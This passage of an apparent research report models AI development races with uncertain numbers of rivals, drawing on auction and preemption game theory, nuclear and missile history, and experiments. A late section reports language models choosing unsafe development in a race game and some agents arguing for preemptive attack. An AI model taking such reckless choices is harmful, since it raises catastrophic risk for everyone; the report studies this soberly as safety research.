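Underestimating the size of the field has the opposite effect. If all developers believed the average was 1.5 or less, they would all choose complete safety. This would work only as long as they all made the same mistake, since a developer with a better estimate could win by being slightly less careful.

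States have overestimated rivals in the past, though the examples here concern a rival's progress rather than the number of rivals. Albert Einstein urged the American government to act on nuclear research, but Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as later saying that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." They also describe the race to build intercontinental missiles, in which Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

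The American build-up continued, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. In the calculations above, developers correct their behaviour as soon as they correct their beliefs, but a government that has already built factories and made commitments may not.

### When rivals arrive together

Developers may not enter independently, although a Poisson game assumes they do. Suppose that chips are equally likely to be cheap or expensive, and that an average of three developers enter when chips are cheap and one when chips are expensive. The overall average is still two.

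Under the size-weighting rule, a developer that doesn't know the price of chips elsewhere should put the chance that they are cheap at 75%, so it expects 2.5 rivals instead of two. If nobody knows any capabilities, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.68, and the probability of disaster rises from 22% to 25%.

By at least one measure, correlated entry makes developers more careful. When they expect 2.5 rivals, they choose a safety level of 0.68, compared with 0.6 if entry were independent. The number of rivals varies more when entry is correlated, so small fields are more likely, which again makes care more worthwhile.

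If developers know their own capability, correlation makes almost no difference to the probability of disaster, which is 17% with or without it, excluding cases in which nobody is racing. Either way, a developer has about a 13% chance of being alone, and this chance makes weak developers careful.

### Planning for the worst count

A developer may not know what probabilities to give to different numbers of rivals, a situation economists call ambiguity. *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders* (Levin and Ozdenoren, 2004) studies bidders who respond to ambiguity by judging each bid by its expected result under the worst probabilities they consider possible.

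If a developer thinks the average number of rivals could be anything from one to four and plans for the worst case, it chooses a safety level of 0.375, the same level it would choose if it were certain the average was four. With e = 1, more rivals can only reduce its chance of winning, so four is always the worst case. If all developers reason this way and the true average is two, the probability of disaster is 54%. In this model, planning for the worst case makes a developer more reckless because the outcome it is guarding against is losing the race.

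A still more pessimistic developer would plan for the largest number of rivals it thought possible. If it thought it might have anywhere from none to four, it would act as if it had exactly four. Its safety level would then be 0.3, and if it knew its own capability, it would take no precautions when it was very weak. A developer that planned for an average of four rivals would still see about a 1.8% chance of having none, so it would be completely careful if its capability were 0.

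The result also depends heavily on the largest number of rivals a developer considers possible. If it planned for twelve rivals, its safety level would be about 0.12, even if it had only two. There is no natural maximum to plan for, since a developer can always imagine one more secret project.

Levin and Ozdenoren found that if bidders are more pessimistic than the seller, the seller prefers to hide the number of bidders in a first-price auction, while the bidders would rather know it. Higher bids in an ordinary auction benefit the seller, but in an AI race, bidding higher means building a less safe system, and nobody receives the safety that the winner gives up.

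### Would dislike of risk make developers safer?

Pessimism about the number of rivals differs from disliking risk, which means preferring a certain gain to a gamble with the same average. Isaac, Pevnitskaya and Schnier (2012), in *Individual Behavior and Bidding Heterogeneity in Sealed Bid Auctions*, studied laboratory auctions with an unknown number of bidders. Bids in first-price auctions departed from the predictions for people who care only about average winnings, in a way consistent with a dislike of risk. *Not knowing the competition* used data from real auctions and found that first-price auctions brought in different revenue from English auctions, in which bidders openly raise the price. The difference arose mainly because bidders disliked risk and did not know who else would enter.

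Janssen and Rasmusen explain that when sellers do not know whether they have competitors, charging a high price is a gamble on having none, so sellers who dislike risk tend to charge less. If taking more precautions were also a gamble on having no rivals, developers who disliked risk would take fewer.

The comparison does not hold here, however. A seller that lowers its price exchanges a large uncertain profit for a smaller, more certain one, but a developer that lowers its safety level becomes more likely both to win and to cause a disaster, so its result is no more certain. When e is 1, the developer's own safe victory is the only good outcome and all others are equally bad, so it wants the highest possible chance of that victory, whatever it thinks about risk.

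When e is less than 1, a developer ranks a rival's safe victory between its own victory and disaster. A risk-averse developer would value this middle outcome more highly relative to a gamble between the other two. This has the same effect as lower enmity, so the developer would be more careful.

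## What does a developer do when it cannot tell whether any rival exists?

A real developer that has built a powerful system must keep deciding whether to test it for another week or release it, whereas the developers in these calculations choose a safety level only once. Waiting another week carries little risk if nobody else is close, but the developer could lose the race if a rival is about to finish. Economists call this a preemption game, in which each player chooses when to act and acting first brings an advantage. In some of these games, players do not know whether they have a rival.

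### Playing against a ghost

*Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game* (De Angelis and Ekström, 2019) studies two investors who watch the value of the same business opportunity fluctuate randomly. Whoever invests first gets the opportunity, and the other gets nothing. Neither knows whether the other exists, and each puts the probability at p.

A lone investor would wait until the opportunity was valuable enough. An investor with a rival cannot follow a fixed plan, because the rival would invest just before it. In equilibrium, each investor therefore picks its moment at random. Every moment it might pick must give the same expected payoff, since it would otherwise avoid the worse ones. The latest is the moment a lone investor would choose. Anyone who waits that long will lose to a rival if there is one, and so wins only when it is alone. The expected payoff is therefore

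(1 − p)V,

where V is the value of the opportunity to an investor without rivals. As in the race with an unknown number of developers, a player can always bet on being alone, and here it expects to gain no more than that bet is worth. *The de Finetti problem with unknown competition* (2022) notes that the same formula appears in several games of this kind, although a general proof was still missing.

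In De Angelis and Ekström's example, investing costs 1, and a lone investor would wait until the opportunity was worth 2. If p is 50%, neither investor acts until the value reaches 1.17, and an investor that exists has a 50% chance of having acted by the time the value reaches 1.27. These figures, and the others for this example, are this report's own calculations from the published formulas.

Each investor also learns from the other's inaction. A rival would probably have invested by the time the value reached 1.5, so if nobody has, the chance that a rival exists falls from 50% to 11%. If nobody has invested by the time the value reaches 2, that chance falls to zero.

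This works only if the investors find the opportunity early. If the opportunity is already worth 1.5 when the game begins, they have learned nothing from each other's inaction, and both invest immediately if p is above 20%. If the investors disagree about p, the one who thinks a rival is more likely invests sooner. In an AI race, the more suspicious developer would therefore tend to be the first to cut its testing short.

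### Rivals that enter in secret

The rival in the ghost game either exists from the start or never exists. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010), two competitors instead enter at random times, for example when each has an idea. Each competitor's entry stays hidden until it acts, perhaps by patenting the idea, which ends the game. If the first to act does so at time t, it receives L(t) and the other receives nothing.

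The value L(t) depends on the date, not on how long the player has had the idea. It is negative at first, then rises to a peak and declines. If both players were known to be present from the start, each would try to act just before the other, so one would act as soon as L(t) reached zero and neither would gain anything. A player that knew it had no rival would wait for the peak.

With secret entry, the equilibrium depends on two dates, which can be called A and B. Nobody acts before A. Players who enter before B act at some point between A and B, while those who enter later act immediately. At B, the growth rate of the value equals h, the rate at which a rival enters, given that it has not done so yet:

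L′(B)/L(B) = h(B).

Before B, waiting would be worthwhile if the only danger were a rival that had yet to enter. After B, even that danger is too great. Date A then follows from the condition that acting at A and waiting until B must be equally good. If F(B) is the chance that a rival has entered by B,

L(A) = (1 − F(B)) × L(B).

Suppose the value of a release rises from 0 in month 12 to a peak of 1 in month 24, and equals 1 − ((24 − t)/12)² in any month t between them. Suppose also that each competitor enters at a rate of 5% a month. Then A is month 14.2 and B is month 20.7. The table, also this report's own calculation, shows what a developer should believe about its one potential rival if nobody has released anything.

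| Month | Value of releasing first | Chance that the rival has entered | Rate at which the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 14.2 | 0.33 | 51% | 42% a month |
| 16 | 0.56 | 24% | 20% a month |
| 18 | 0.75 | 7% | 11% a month |
| 20.7 | 0.92 | 0% | 5% a month |
| 24 | 1 | 0% | 5% a month |

Until month 14.2, the developer becomes steadily more worried, because the rival has had more time to enter and has no reason to act yet. After that, each month without a release makes the developer less worried. By month 16, there is a 45% chance that the rival has not entered and a 59% chance that it has not released anything. If there has been no release, the chance that the rival has not entered is therefore 45/59, or 76%.

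A developer that enters after month 20.7 can be sure that it is the first, because any earlier entrant would already have acted. It still releases immediately, even though it knows it has no rival yet, because one could enter and release at any moment.

The pressure to act is therefore greatest just after A and declines until B. If entry becomes easier over time, the pressure rises again after B, so Bobtcheff and Mariotti predict that patenting will follow a U shape. In AI, better algorithms may likewise make entry easier over time.

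Secrecy preserves some of the gains that competitors would lose in an open race. A developer that enters before month 14.2 expects a payoff of 0.33, compared with zero if both were known to be present from the start. Each can risk waiting because the other may not have entered. Waiting makes a developer look absent, which encourages its rival to wait too. With an entry rate of 1% a month, the expected payoff would be 0.79 and nobody would act before month 18.5, while at 20% a month the payoff would be only 0.02.

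### A known rival with hidden progress

A rival's silence means something different when the rival is known to exist. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that know about each other but keep their progress secret. Each firm's innovation gains value in random jumps, and each firm decides when to patent. In the equilibrium the paper studies, a firm patents once its innovation's value reaches a threshold, which falls over time.

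The standard falls because the rival has had longer to make progress. If the rival has not patented yet, its innovation must still be below the standard, but it is increasingly likely to be close. Each firm therefore becomes more afraid of losing and settles for a weaker result. But in the ghost game, silence suggests there is no rival. An AI company that hears nothing has reason to worry more each month if its competitor is well known, but may have reason to worry less if it only suspects a secret project.

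Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the race would end sooner, on average, if the firms could see each other's progress. The firms would immediately lower their standards to about the level they approach only after a long time in the secret race. Even with secrecy, they stop earlier than a team that shared its information and profits would, at least if each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation.

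A larger prize can make firms wait longer to patent. Stronger patents make today's innovation more valuable, but they also increase what a firm could gain from improving it. The second effect can be larger when research is expensive compared with developing the innovation.

### How long to test a breakthrough

In Bobtcheff and Mariotti's model, a newcomer can release a product just as good as that of a competitor that entered a year earlier. Safety testing is different, because a developer cannot test a system before building it. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) makes the value of a breakthrough depend on how long its owner has worked on it. Its examples include a software company looking for bugs and a drug company deciding how many tests to run before applying for approval.

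Charles Darwin was torn between writing a complete account of natural selection and quickly publishing a sketch. In 1858, he discovered that he had a rival when he received a parcel from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the same idea. Darwin then decided to publish the sketch, and the Linnean Society heard both men's papers on 1 July that year.

When breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, every researcher spends the same time m developing one. With N researchers, the equilibrium condition is

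L′(m)/L(m) = (N − 1)λ.

Here, too, the researcher stops when the benefit of further work no longer makes up for the risk of losing. For an AI example, suppose that m months of testing make a system safe with probability 1 − (1 − m/12)², so that a full year makes it completely safe. If each developer has breakthroughs at a rate of 5% a month, the text's own calculation gives these results:

| Potential rivals | Months of testing | Chance that the released system is safe |
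|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 100% |
| One | 8.7 | 92% |
| Two | 6.4 | 78% |
| Four | 4.0 | 56% |
| Nine | 2.0 | 31% |

Every developer does some testing, because its rivals may not have had a breakthrough yet. If two developers knew they had both just made a breakthrough, competition would leave no time for testing.

The model also shows what happens when researchers are unequal. The one that has breakthroughs more often develops each of them for longer, because it has less to fear from its slower rival. If its breakthroughs become even more frequent, the slower researcher cuts its development time further. A strong newcomer could therefore lead a weaker AI developer to test less, even if the newcomer tested thoroughly. But high standards can also spread, because when one researcher gains more from extra work and so takes longer, its rival is under less pressure and can take longer too.

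Tests also provide information. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models players who can learn more before deciding whether to take a risky action. If learning is easy enough, fear of being overtaken widens the range of beliefs at which players act immediately. The players who stop learning are the relatively optimistic ones. In AI, these would be developers that already thought their system was probably safe, and they would be the least likely to discover that they were wrong.

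### Hidden firms and the fight for second place

In another group of models, companies that already know each other also face unknown entrants. In Pereira and Armada (2004), *The Optimal Decision to Invest in a Duopoly Market*, two known firms are considering entering a market with room for only two. A hidden competitor may take one of the places at any moment. Once one known firm has entered, the other could wait for better conditions but might lose the last place.

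Even a small chance of hidden entry makes the second firm enter sooner. With the paper's numbers, a market size of 2.4 is just enough to cover the cost of entry. The paper's formula implies that the second firm would wait for a size of 7.6 if there were no hidden competitors, but only 4.9 if one arrived at a rate of 5% a year. If a hidden firm takes the first place, both known firms rush for the second, and neither can gain by waiting.

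As hidden competitors become more likely, the first firm to enter initially invests earlier, but once they are likely enough, it invests later. Its reward for being first is a period without competition, which a hidden entrant could cut short. *Entry deterrence and hidden competition* (Lavrutich, Huisman and Kort, 2014) reports that a later version, *Optimal Investment Decisions for Two Positioned Firms Competing in a Duopoly Market* (Armada, Kryzanowski and Pereira, 2011), finds that more hidden competition makes the leader invest later and the follower sooner.

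Lavrutich and colleagues also let firms choose how much capacity to build. A leader can sometimes delay its follower by building so much that little of the market is left. Hidden competition makes this more expensive because the follower is more eager to enter. Unknown entrants might likewise make it harder for an AI company to deter a known rival by building enormous data centres.

In these models, the hidden firms arrive at a fixed rate and do not plan. The rate stays the same however long the market has been quiet, so the known firms learn nothing from a period without arrivals. In Pereira and Armada (2013), *Investment decisions under hidden competition*, all potential entrants stay hidden until they act.

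### What changes when everyone shares the disaster

None of these models includes a disaster that harms the loser as well as the winner. To see how such a disaster would matter, suppose the values in Bobtcheff and Mariotti's example are the chances that a system released in a given month is safe. Later systems are more likely to be safe because everyone can use the same public safety research. After month 24, systems are completely safe, but their value slowly falls the longer the developer waits.

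If enmity, e, is 1, a developer values both a disaster and losing to a safe rival at 0, so the equilibrium does not change. The first system released causes a disaster 45% of the time, although waiting until month 24 would have removed the danger.

If e is less than 1, a developer that is overtaken still receives 1 − e times the chance that the rival's system is safe. It therefore has less to lose from waiting, and the condition for B becomes

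L′(B)/L(B) = e × h(B).

With enmity e = 0.5, releases begin in month 16.1 instead of 14.2, and developers that entered early may wait until month 22.2 instead of 20.7. The probability of disaster falls from 45% to 28%. These results come from the text itself and assume both developers have the same enmity.

Published models with a consolation prize support the same conclusion. *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation* (Ekström and Wang, 2024) adds a consolation prize to the ghost game. For equally placed players, and under a condition on how the prize changes over time, the expected payoff becomes (1 − p)V + pW, where W is the value of the consolation prize. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that everyone develops ideas for longer when losing researchers have a fallback, such as the chance to publish in a less prestigious journal.

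In the ghost game and in Bobtcheff and Mariotti's model, silence is reassuring because a rival that was ready would eventually act in public. Silence is less reassuring in AI, because a company can use a powerful model internally without releasing it, and a government may never announce one. Silence can even be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

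In the models, the race also ends with the first release, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If several companies instead keep releasing stronger systems, a developer that loses one round can compete in the next, so it has less reason to cut its testing short. However, each new system could also cause a disaster.

### The German bomb

The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, Einstein warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and pointed to signs of German interest. In 1942, the US Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, and the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. German research continued on a small scale, but the Allies did not know its extent.

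The Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence unit, followed the advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The mission kept searching, and in April 1945 it found an unfinished experimental reactor in Haigerloch. Germany surrendered on 8 May. The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb on 16 July, eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

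The project started out of fear of Germany but continued for other reasons. One was the war against Japan, which was still going on. The committee overseeing the project had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. Another was the money already spent. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation.

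Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at the end of that year, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost all the other scientists stayed.

In the models, a developer that learns it has no rival immediately changes its plans, because winning the race was its only reason to hurry. But by late 1944 the Manhattan Project had a huge workforce, a nearly finished weapon and several uses for it besides winning the race. Better intelligence in 1942 might have made more difference.

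### The missile gap

In the case of the missile gap, the rival was real, but Americans overestimated its strength. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Spy satellites began returning photographs that August, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still well above the actual number of four.

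Fear was only one reason for the high estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, had consistently given higher figures than the other services. The gap also gave Democrats a way to attack a Republican administration on defence.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, explained in a 1967 speech why the American build-up had continued after the correction. The government had planned for the missiles the Soviet Union could build, not just those it had. Satellites could count launchers but could not show what the Soviet Union intended to build. McNamara said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. This concern about future missiles resembles that of Bobtcheff and Mariotti's late entrants, which know they have no rival yet but hurry because one could appear.

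By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. One reason for the Soviet expansion was the country's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but another was probably the American build-up, which would mean that the United States helped to create the rival it had once imagined.

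## How much does it matter who the rivals are?

A developer could know who all its rivals are and still not know what they intend. It would need a different plan for five rivals that would stop if others stopped than for five that would never stop, but it could not tell from a list of names which kind it faced. American intelligence had a similar problem after 1961, when it could count Soviet missile launchers but could not tell what Soviet leaders intended.

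### What a name stands for

In the models so far, two rivals of the same type are interchangeable, a property that *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* calls semi-anonymity. In an AI race, a rival's type includes its goals, which determine whether it is racing at all. The dispute over China is mainly about whether it is racing. A rival's type also includes its enmity and tolerance of risk, which determine how much safety it will give up to win, and its willingness to stop when others stop, which determines whether anyone else's restraint achieves much.

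Nationality, for example, matters if developers would mind a foreign victory more than a domestic one. Suppose two countries have two developers each on average, both numbers follow Poisson distributions, and nobody knows any developer's capability. Each developer then expects four rivals. With a capability weight of 1.5 and an enmity of 1 towards everyone, developers choose a safety level of 0.375. If their enmity towards developers in their own country is only 0.25, they choose 0.6. If it is 0.25 towards everyone, they choose complete safety. These results are this report's own calculations, using average enmity in the earlier formula s = μ/(eλ).

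### Two firms that are willing to stop

Fudenberg and Koh study willingness to stop in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. While either firm continues, both face a hazard that depends on the more advanced technology.

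If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain threshold. If the two firms are level and one stops, the other could continue and increase its profit at some percentage rate, but it would risk losing everything at the hazard rate. It therefore stops once the hazard rate is at least as high as the growth rate of its profit. At that point, either firm can safely stop first, because the other will see this and stop too. The argument also works for more than two firms, because the last one still racing would stop, so the one before it can stop as well, and so on.

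In one of the paper's examples, with time measured in years, better technology increases a firm's profit at a rate of 30% a year. Taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year, so it reaches the threshold of 80% after about 3.5 years. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 years, and the race lasts at least that long in every equilibrium.

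The threshold limits the race but does not make it safe. By the text's calculation, the chance that disaster has already happened is 44% after 1.9 years and 78% after 3.5 years. The limit also depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. If they could restart, threats to do so could prolong the race, but could also persuade firms to stop earlier.

When a firm takes time to learn that its rival has stopped, whichever firm stops first falls behind, and the danger continues while the other keeps racing. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping remains one. In another of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress increases its profit at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress reduces that profit at a rate of 25% a year, and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Both firms would do best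 to stop immediately. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 years, so two firms that are sure of each other's willingness to stop need very little monitoring.

### A rival that never stops

The result changes when each firm might be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a real firm could behave the same way if it did not believe in the danger. A firm that stops while such a rival continues gives up profit without helping to prevent the disaster.

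A willing firm's behavior depends on how likely it thinks the other firm is to be willing too. In the same example, with an average detection lag of three years, there are three zones. The percentages are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What two willing firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 7.5% | Both race until disaster, in every equilibrium |
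| 7.5% to 24% | Either both stop at once or both race until disaster |
| Above 24% | Both may stop at once, and the chance that they race forever is limited |

In the lowest zone, two firms that are both willing to stop still race to disaster because neither believes the other is willing. In the middle zone, each will stop if it expects the other to stop at the same time, but neither will stop first. In the highest zone, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely to keep racing. The chance that two willing firms race forever is then at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being willing, that chance is at most about 10%.

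That 10% applies only when both firms are willing. If even one never stops, the hazard continues and disaster is eventually certain. If each firm has a 50% chance of being willing, there is a 75% chance that at least one never stops. By the text's calculation, each firm's chance of being willing would have to be at least 95% to keep the overall probability of disaster below 10%. A firm may therefore trust its rival enough to stop first even when that level of trust is far too low to make the race safe.

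Firms also need more trust to give up a less dangerous race, because it is more tempting to continue. With an average lag of one year and a hazard of 1 a year, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the chance that a rival is willing is below 11%. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, that threshold rises to 25%, again by the text's calculation.

### Waiting for proof

Faster detection can make willing firms less likely to stop. The next table shows why, for a firm that puts the chance of a willing rival at about 8%. The figures are the text's own calculations of expected profit, in multiples of the firm's current annual profit. The second and third columns apply if a willing rival is stopping now, and the last two apply if it is waiting for another firm to stop first.

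| Average detection lag | Stop now too | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a lag of three years, a firm that waited for proof would spend too long in danger, so two willing firms can stop together. With a lag of one year, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to see proof before it stops. They can no longer stop together, and stopping first is still worse than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lag of three months, a willing rival would follow soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

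Fudenberg and Koh find that, at this level of trust, faster detection prevents the firms from stopping together once the average lag falls below about 2.3 years, but makes stopping first worthwhile only once the lag falls below about 0.56 years (just under seven months). Even with a lag of three months, two willing firms could have up to a 56% chance of racing forever in the worst equilibrium, because each may wait for the other to stop first. If the chance that a rival is willing is below about 4.7%, even instant detection does not help.

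In this example, monitoring that cut the lag from three years to one would therefore do harm, while cutting it to three months could help. The exact figures depend on the example's very high hazard and on the assumption that firms know how much danger they face.

### One reckless rival in ten

With many rivals, even a small share of reckless ones can be dangerous. In Myerson's Poisson games, the number of reckless rivals is itself Poisson, so if a developer expects λ rivals and a share q of them are reckless, the chance that none is reckless is

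e^(−qλ).

If each rival has a one-in-ten chance of being reckless, the chance that none is reckless is about 0.61 with five expected rivals and 0.14 with twenty. For a developer to be 95% sure that none is reckless, each rival's chance of being reckless would have to be below about one in 100 with five expected rivals, and below about one in 390 with twenty. All the calculations in this section were done for this report.

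In Polborn's model, one reckless rival is enough to cause the disaster, because the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone. In *Racing to Ruin*, one is not always enough, because only the leader's technology affects the hazard. A reckless developer that is far behind adds no danger until it passes the level at which the others stopped. If only one reckless rival in four could ever get that far, the chance of having no dangerous rival among twenty would rise from 0.14 to 0.61. But a weak rival may still get there later, since better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

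The formula also assumes that whether one developer is reckless is independent of whether another is. Suppose instead that recklessness has a common cause, such as weak regulation, so that the share of reckless developers is equally likely to be zero or 20%. The average share is still one in ten, but the chance that none of twenty rivals is reckless is now 0.51. In this case, finding careful rivals is also evidence that the others are careful. After finding five, a developer should lower its estimate of the chance that the share is 20% from one half to about one quarter.

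Reckless developers may be more common among the leaders than in the field as a whole, because skipping precautions lets them move faster. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, people who won a laboratory version of the AI race had chosen the unsafe option 16 percentage points more often than those who lost.

### People in an AI race

Domingos and Han ran that laboratory race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

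Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then lose everything earned in the race. Only the winner faced this risk, which was proportional to their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups. The table compares the share of unsafe choices from the second round onwards with each player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length. The expected earnings were calculated for this report.

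| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points each, if both are always safe | Points each, if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Pairs had nothing to gain by both being safe when the maximum risk was 10%, but a great deal to gain when it was 90%. Even at 90%, participants chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. Nor did participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, predict how they played.

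This may be partly because a participant facing an opponent who was always safe needed only one unsafe round to win the full 100-point prize. In a nine-round race, that one round would carry a risk of at most 10%, even in the most dangerous group.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a participant did next. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just made one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, participants further ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. Domingos and Han had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

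Their evolutionary model includes two types of player that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. When two players of the same type meet, both repeat their first move throughout, so two who start unsafe stay unsafe even though each would respond to a safe move with a safe one. As in the middle zone of *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends on what each player expects or does first, even when both are willing to cooperate.

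When players strongly tend to imitate successful players, this model predicts that the unsafe share goes from 99% to 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises. Real participants responded much less sharply to the rising risk, and the model fits their behavior best when imitation is very noisy.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares people with seven language models playing the same two-player game. It also sorts human play into four rough styles, such as starting cautiously or copying the opponent, and matches each model's play to the closest style. A group is less varied when a large share of it falls into one style.

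| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Share of play in the most common style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| People | 56% | 50% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | 77–83% |

People varied more than any one model. A second method found eleven common patterns of play. The human participants used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. A simple classifier given five rounds of play recognised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% of the time but people only 33% of the time. A rival's type is therefore easier to infer from its name if it is a language model than if it is a person.

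Knowing which model an AI agent uses is a useful clue only if its instructions stay the same. When the researchers told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, the share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher in the boldest role than in the most cautious. A developer facing AI agents would need to know both which model they used and what instructions their owner had given them.

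Other experiments also find differences between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) suggests that agents from different companies may be interchangeable in an auction but not in a negotiation. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them.

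*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a repeated game that ends as soon as anyone attacks. Some agents argued for striking first as a precaution, while others tried to keep the peace because they did not know when the game would end.

In larger races, the rate of unsafe choices showed no clear pattern. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of having more rivals.

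Some models may not have understood the race. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. An unsafe choice by such a model could be an arithmetic mistake rather than a sign of the model's type.

### From players to developers

The share of unsafe choices in these experiments is not an estimate of how many AI developers are reckless. The human participants played for a £2 prize and each decided alone, whereas a company has to answer to investors and regulators. Each participant's risk fell only on that participant, so a reckless winner could not harm their opponent. Participants also saw their opponent's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which real developers cannot see.

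The differences between participants are more relevant. People with the same rules, information and incentives played very differently, so a developer that understood a rival's circumstances perfectly could still misjudge its type. Participants also responded strongly to their opponent's last move, which suggests that recklessness is not always a fixed trait. Some developers that look reckless may be reacting to rivals they believe to be reckless, and the estimate of one in ten would then depend on how everyone else behaved.

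None of these experiments tested the mechanism in *Racing to Ruin*. A test would have to let players stop permanently, make them share the risk of disaster, and delay the news that an opponent had stopped. It would also have to secretly pair some players with a computer that never stops.

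## Is it safer to reveal how many rivals there are?

An inspector, an intelligence agency or a research institute could report whether a rival has stopped, how many developers are racing, or how capable they are. Knowing whether a rival has stopped matters mainly to developers who would stop if others did, but information about the number and capability of rivals can change a race even if nobody is willing to stop.

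### When the count makes no difference

In a lottery contest, telling players how many rivals they have changes how much they spend in a particular race, but not how much they spend on average. In the earlier example, the race has two developers with probability 0.8 and eight with probability 0.2. A developer that does not know the count spends about 0.18V, where V is the value of the prize. This equals the average of what it would spend against one known rival and against seven, so revealing the count does not change the expected total.

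Revealing the count changes which races are the most intense. By the text's calculation, two developers who do not know the count spend a total of 0.36V, while eight spend 1.44V, which is more than the prize's value, V. When the count is revealed, two developers spend a total of 0.5V and eight spend 0.875V.

Lim and Matros proved that disclosing the number of participants does not change expected total effort when every potential player is equally likely to take part. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same for players who keep their skill private and choose which of several contests to enter (*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*).

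Jiao (2011), in *Essays on Contests Design with Stochastic Entry and Information Disclosure*, worked out when the result fails. Suppose that a player's chance of winning is its share of the total of f(x), where x is a player's effort. In the lottery contest, f(x) is simply x. Let H(x) be f(x) divided by its slope, f′(x). If N players know the count, each chooses the effort that satisfies

H(x) = V(N − 1)/N².

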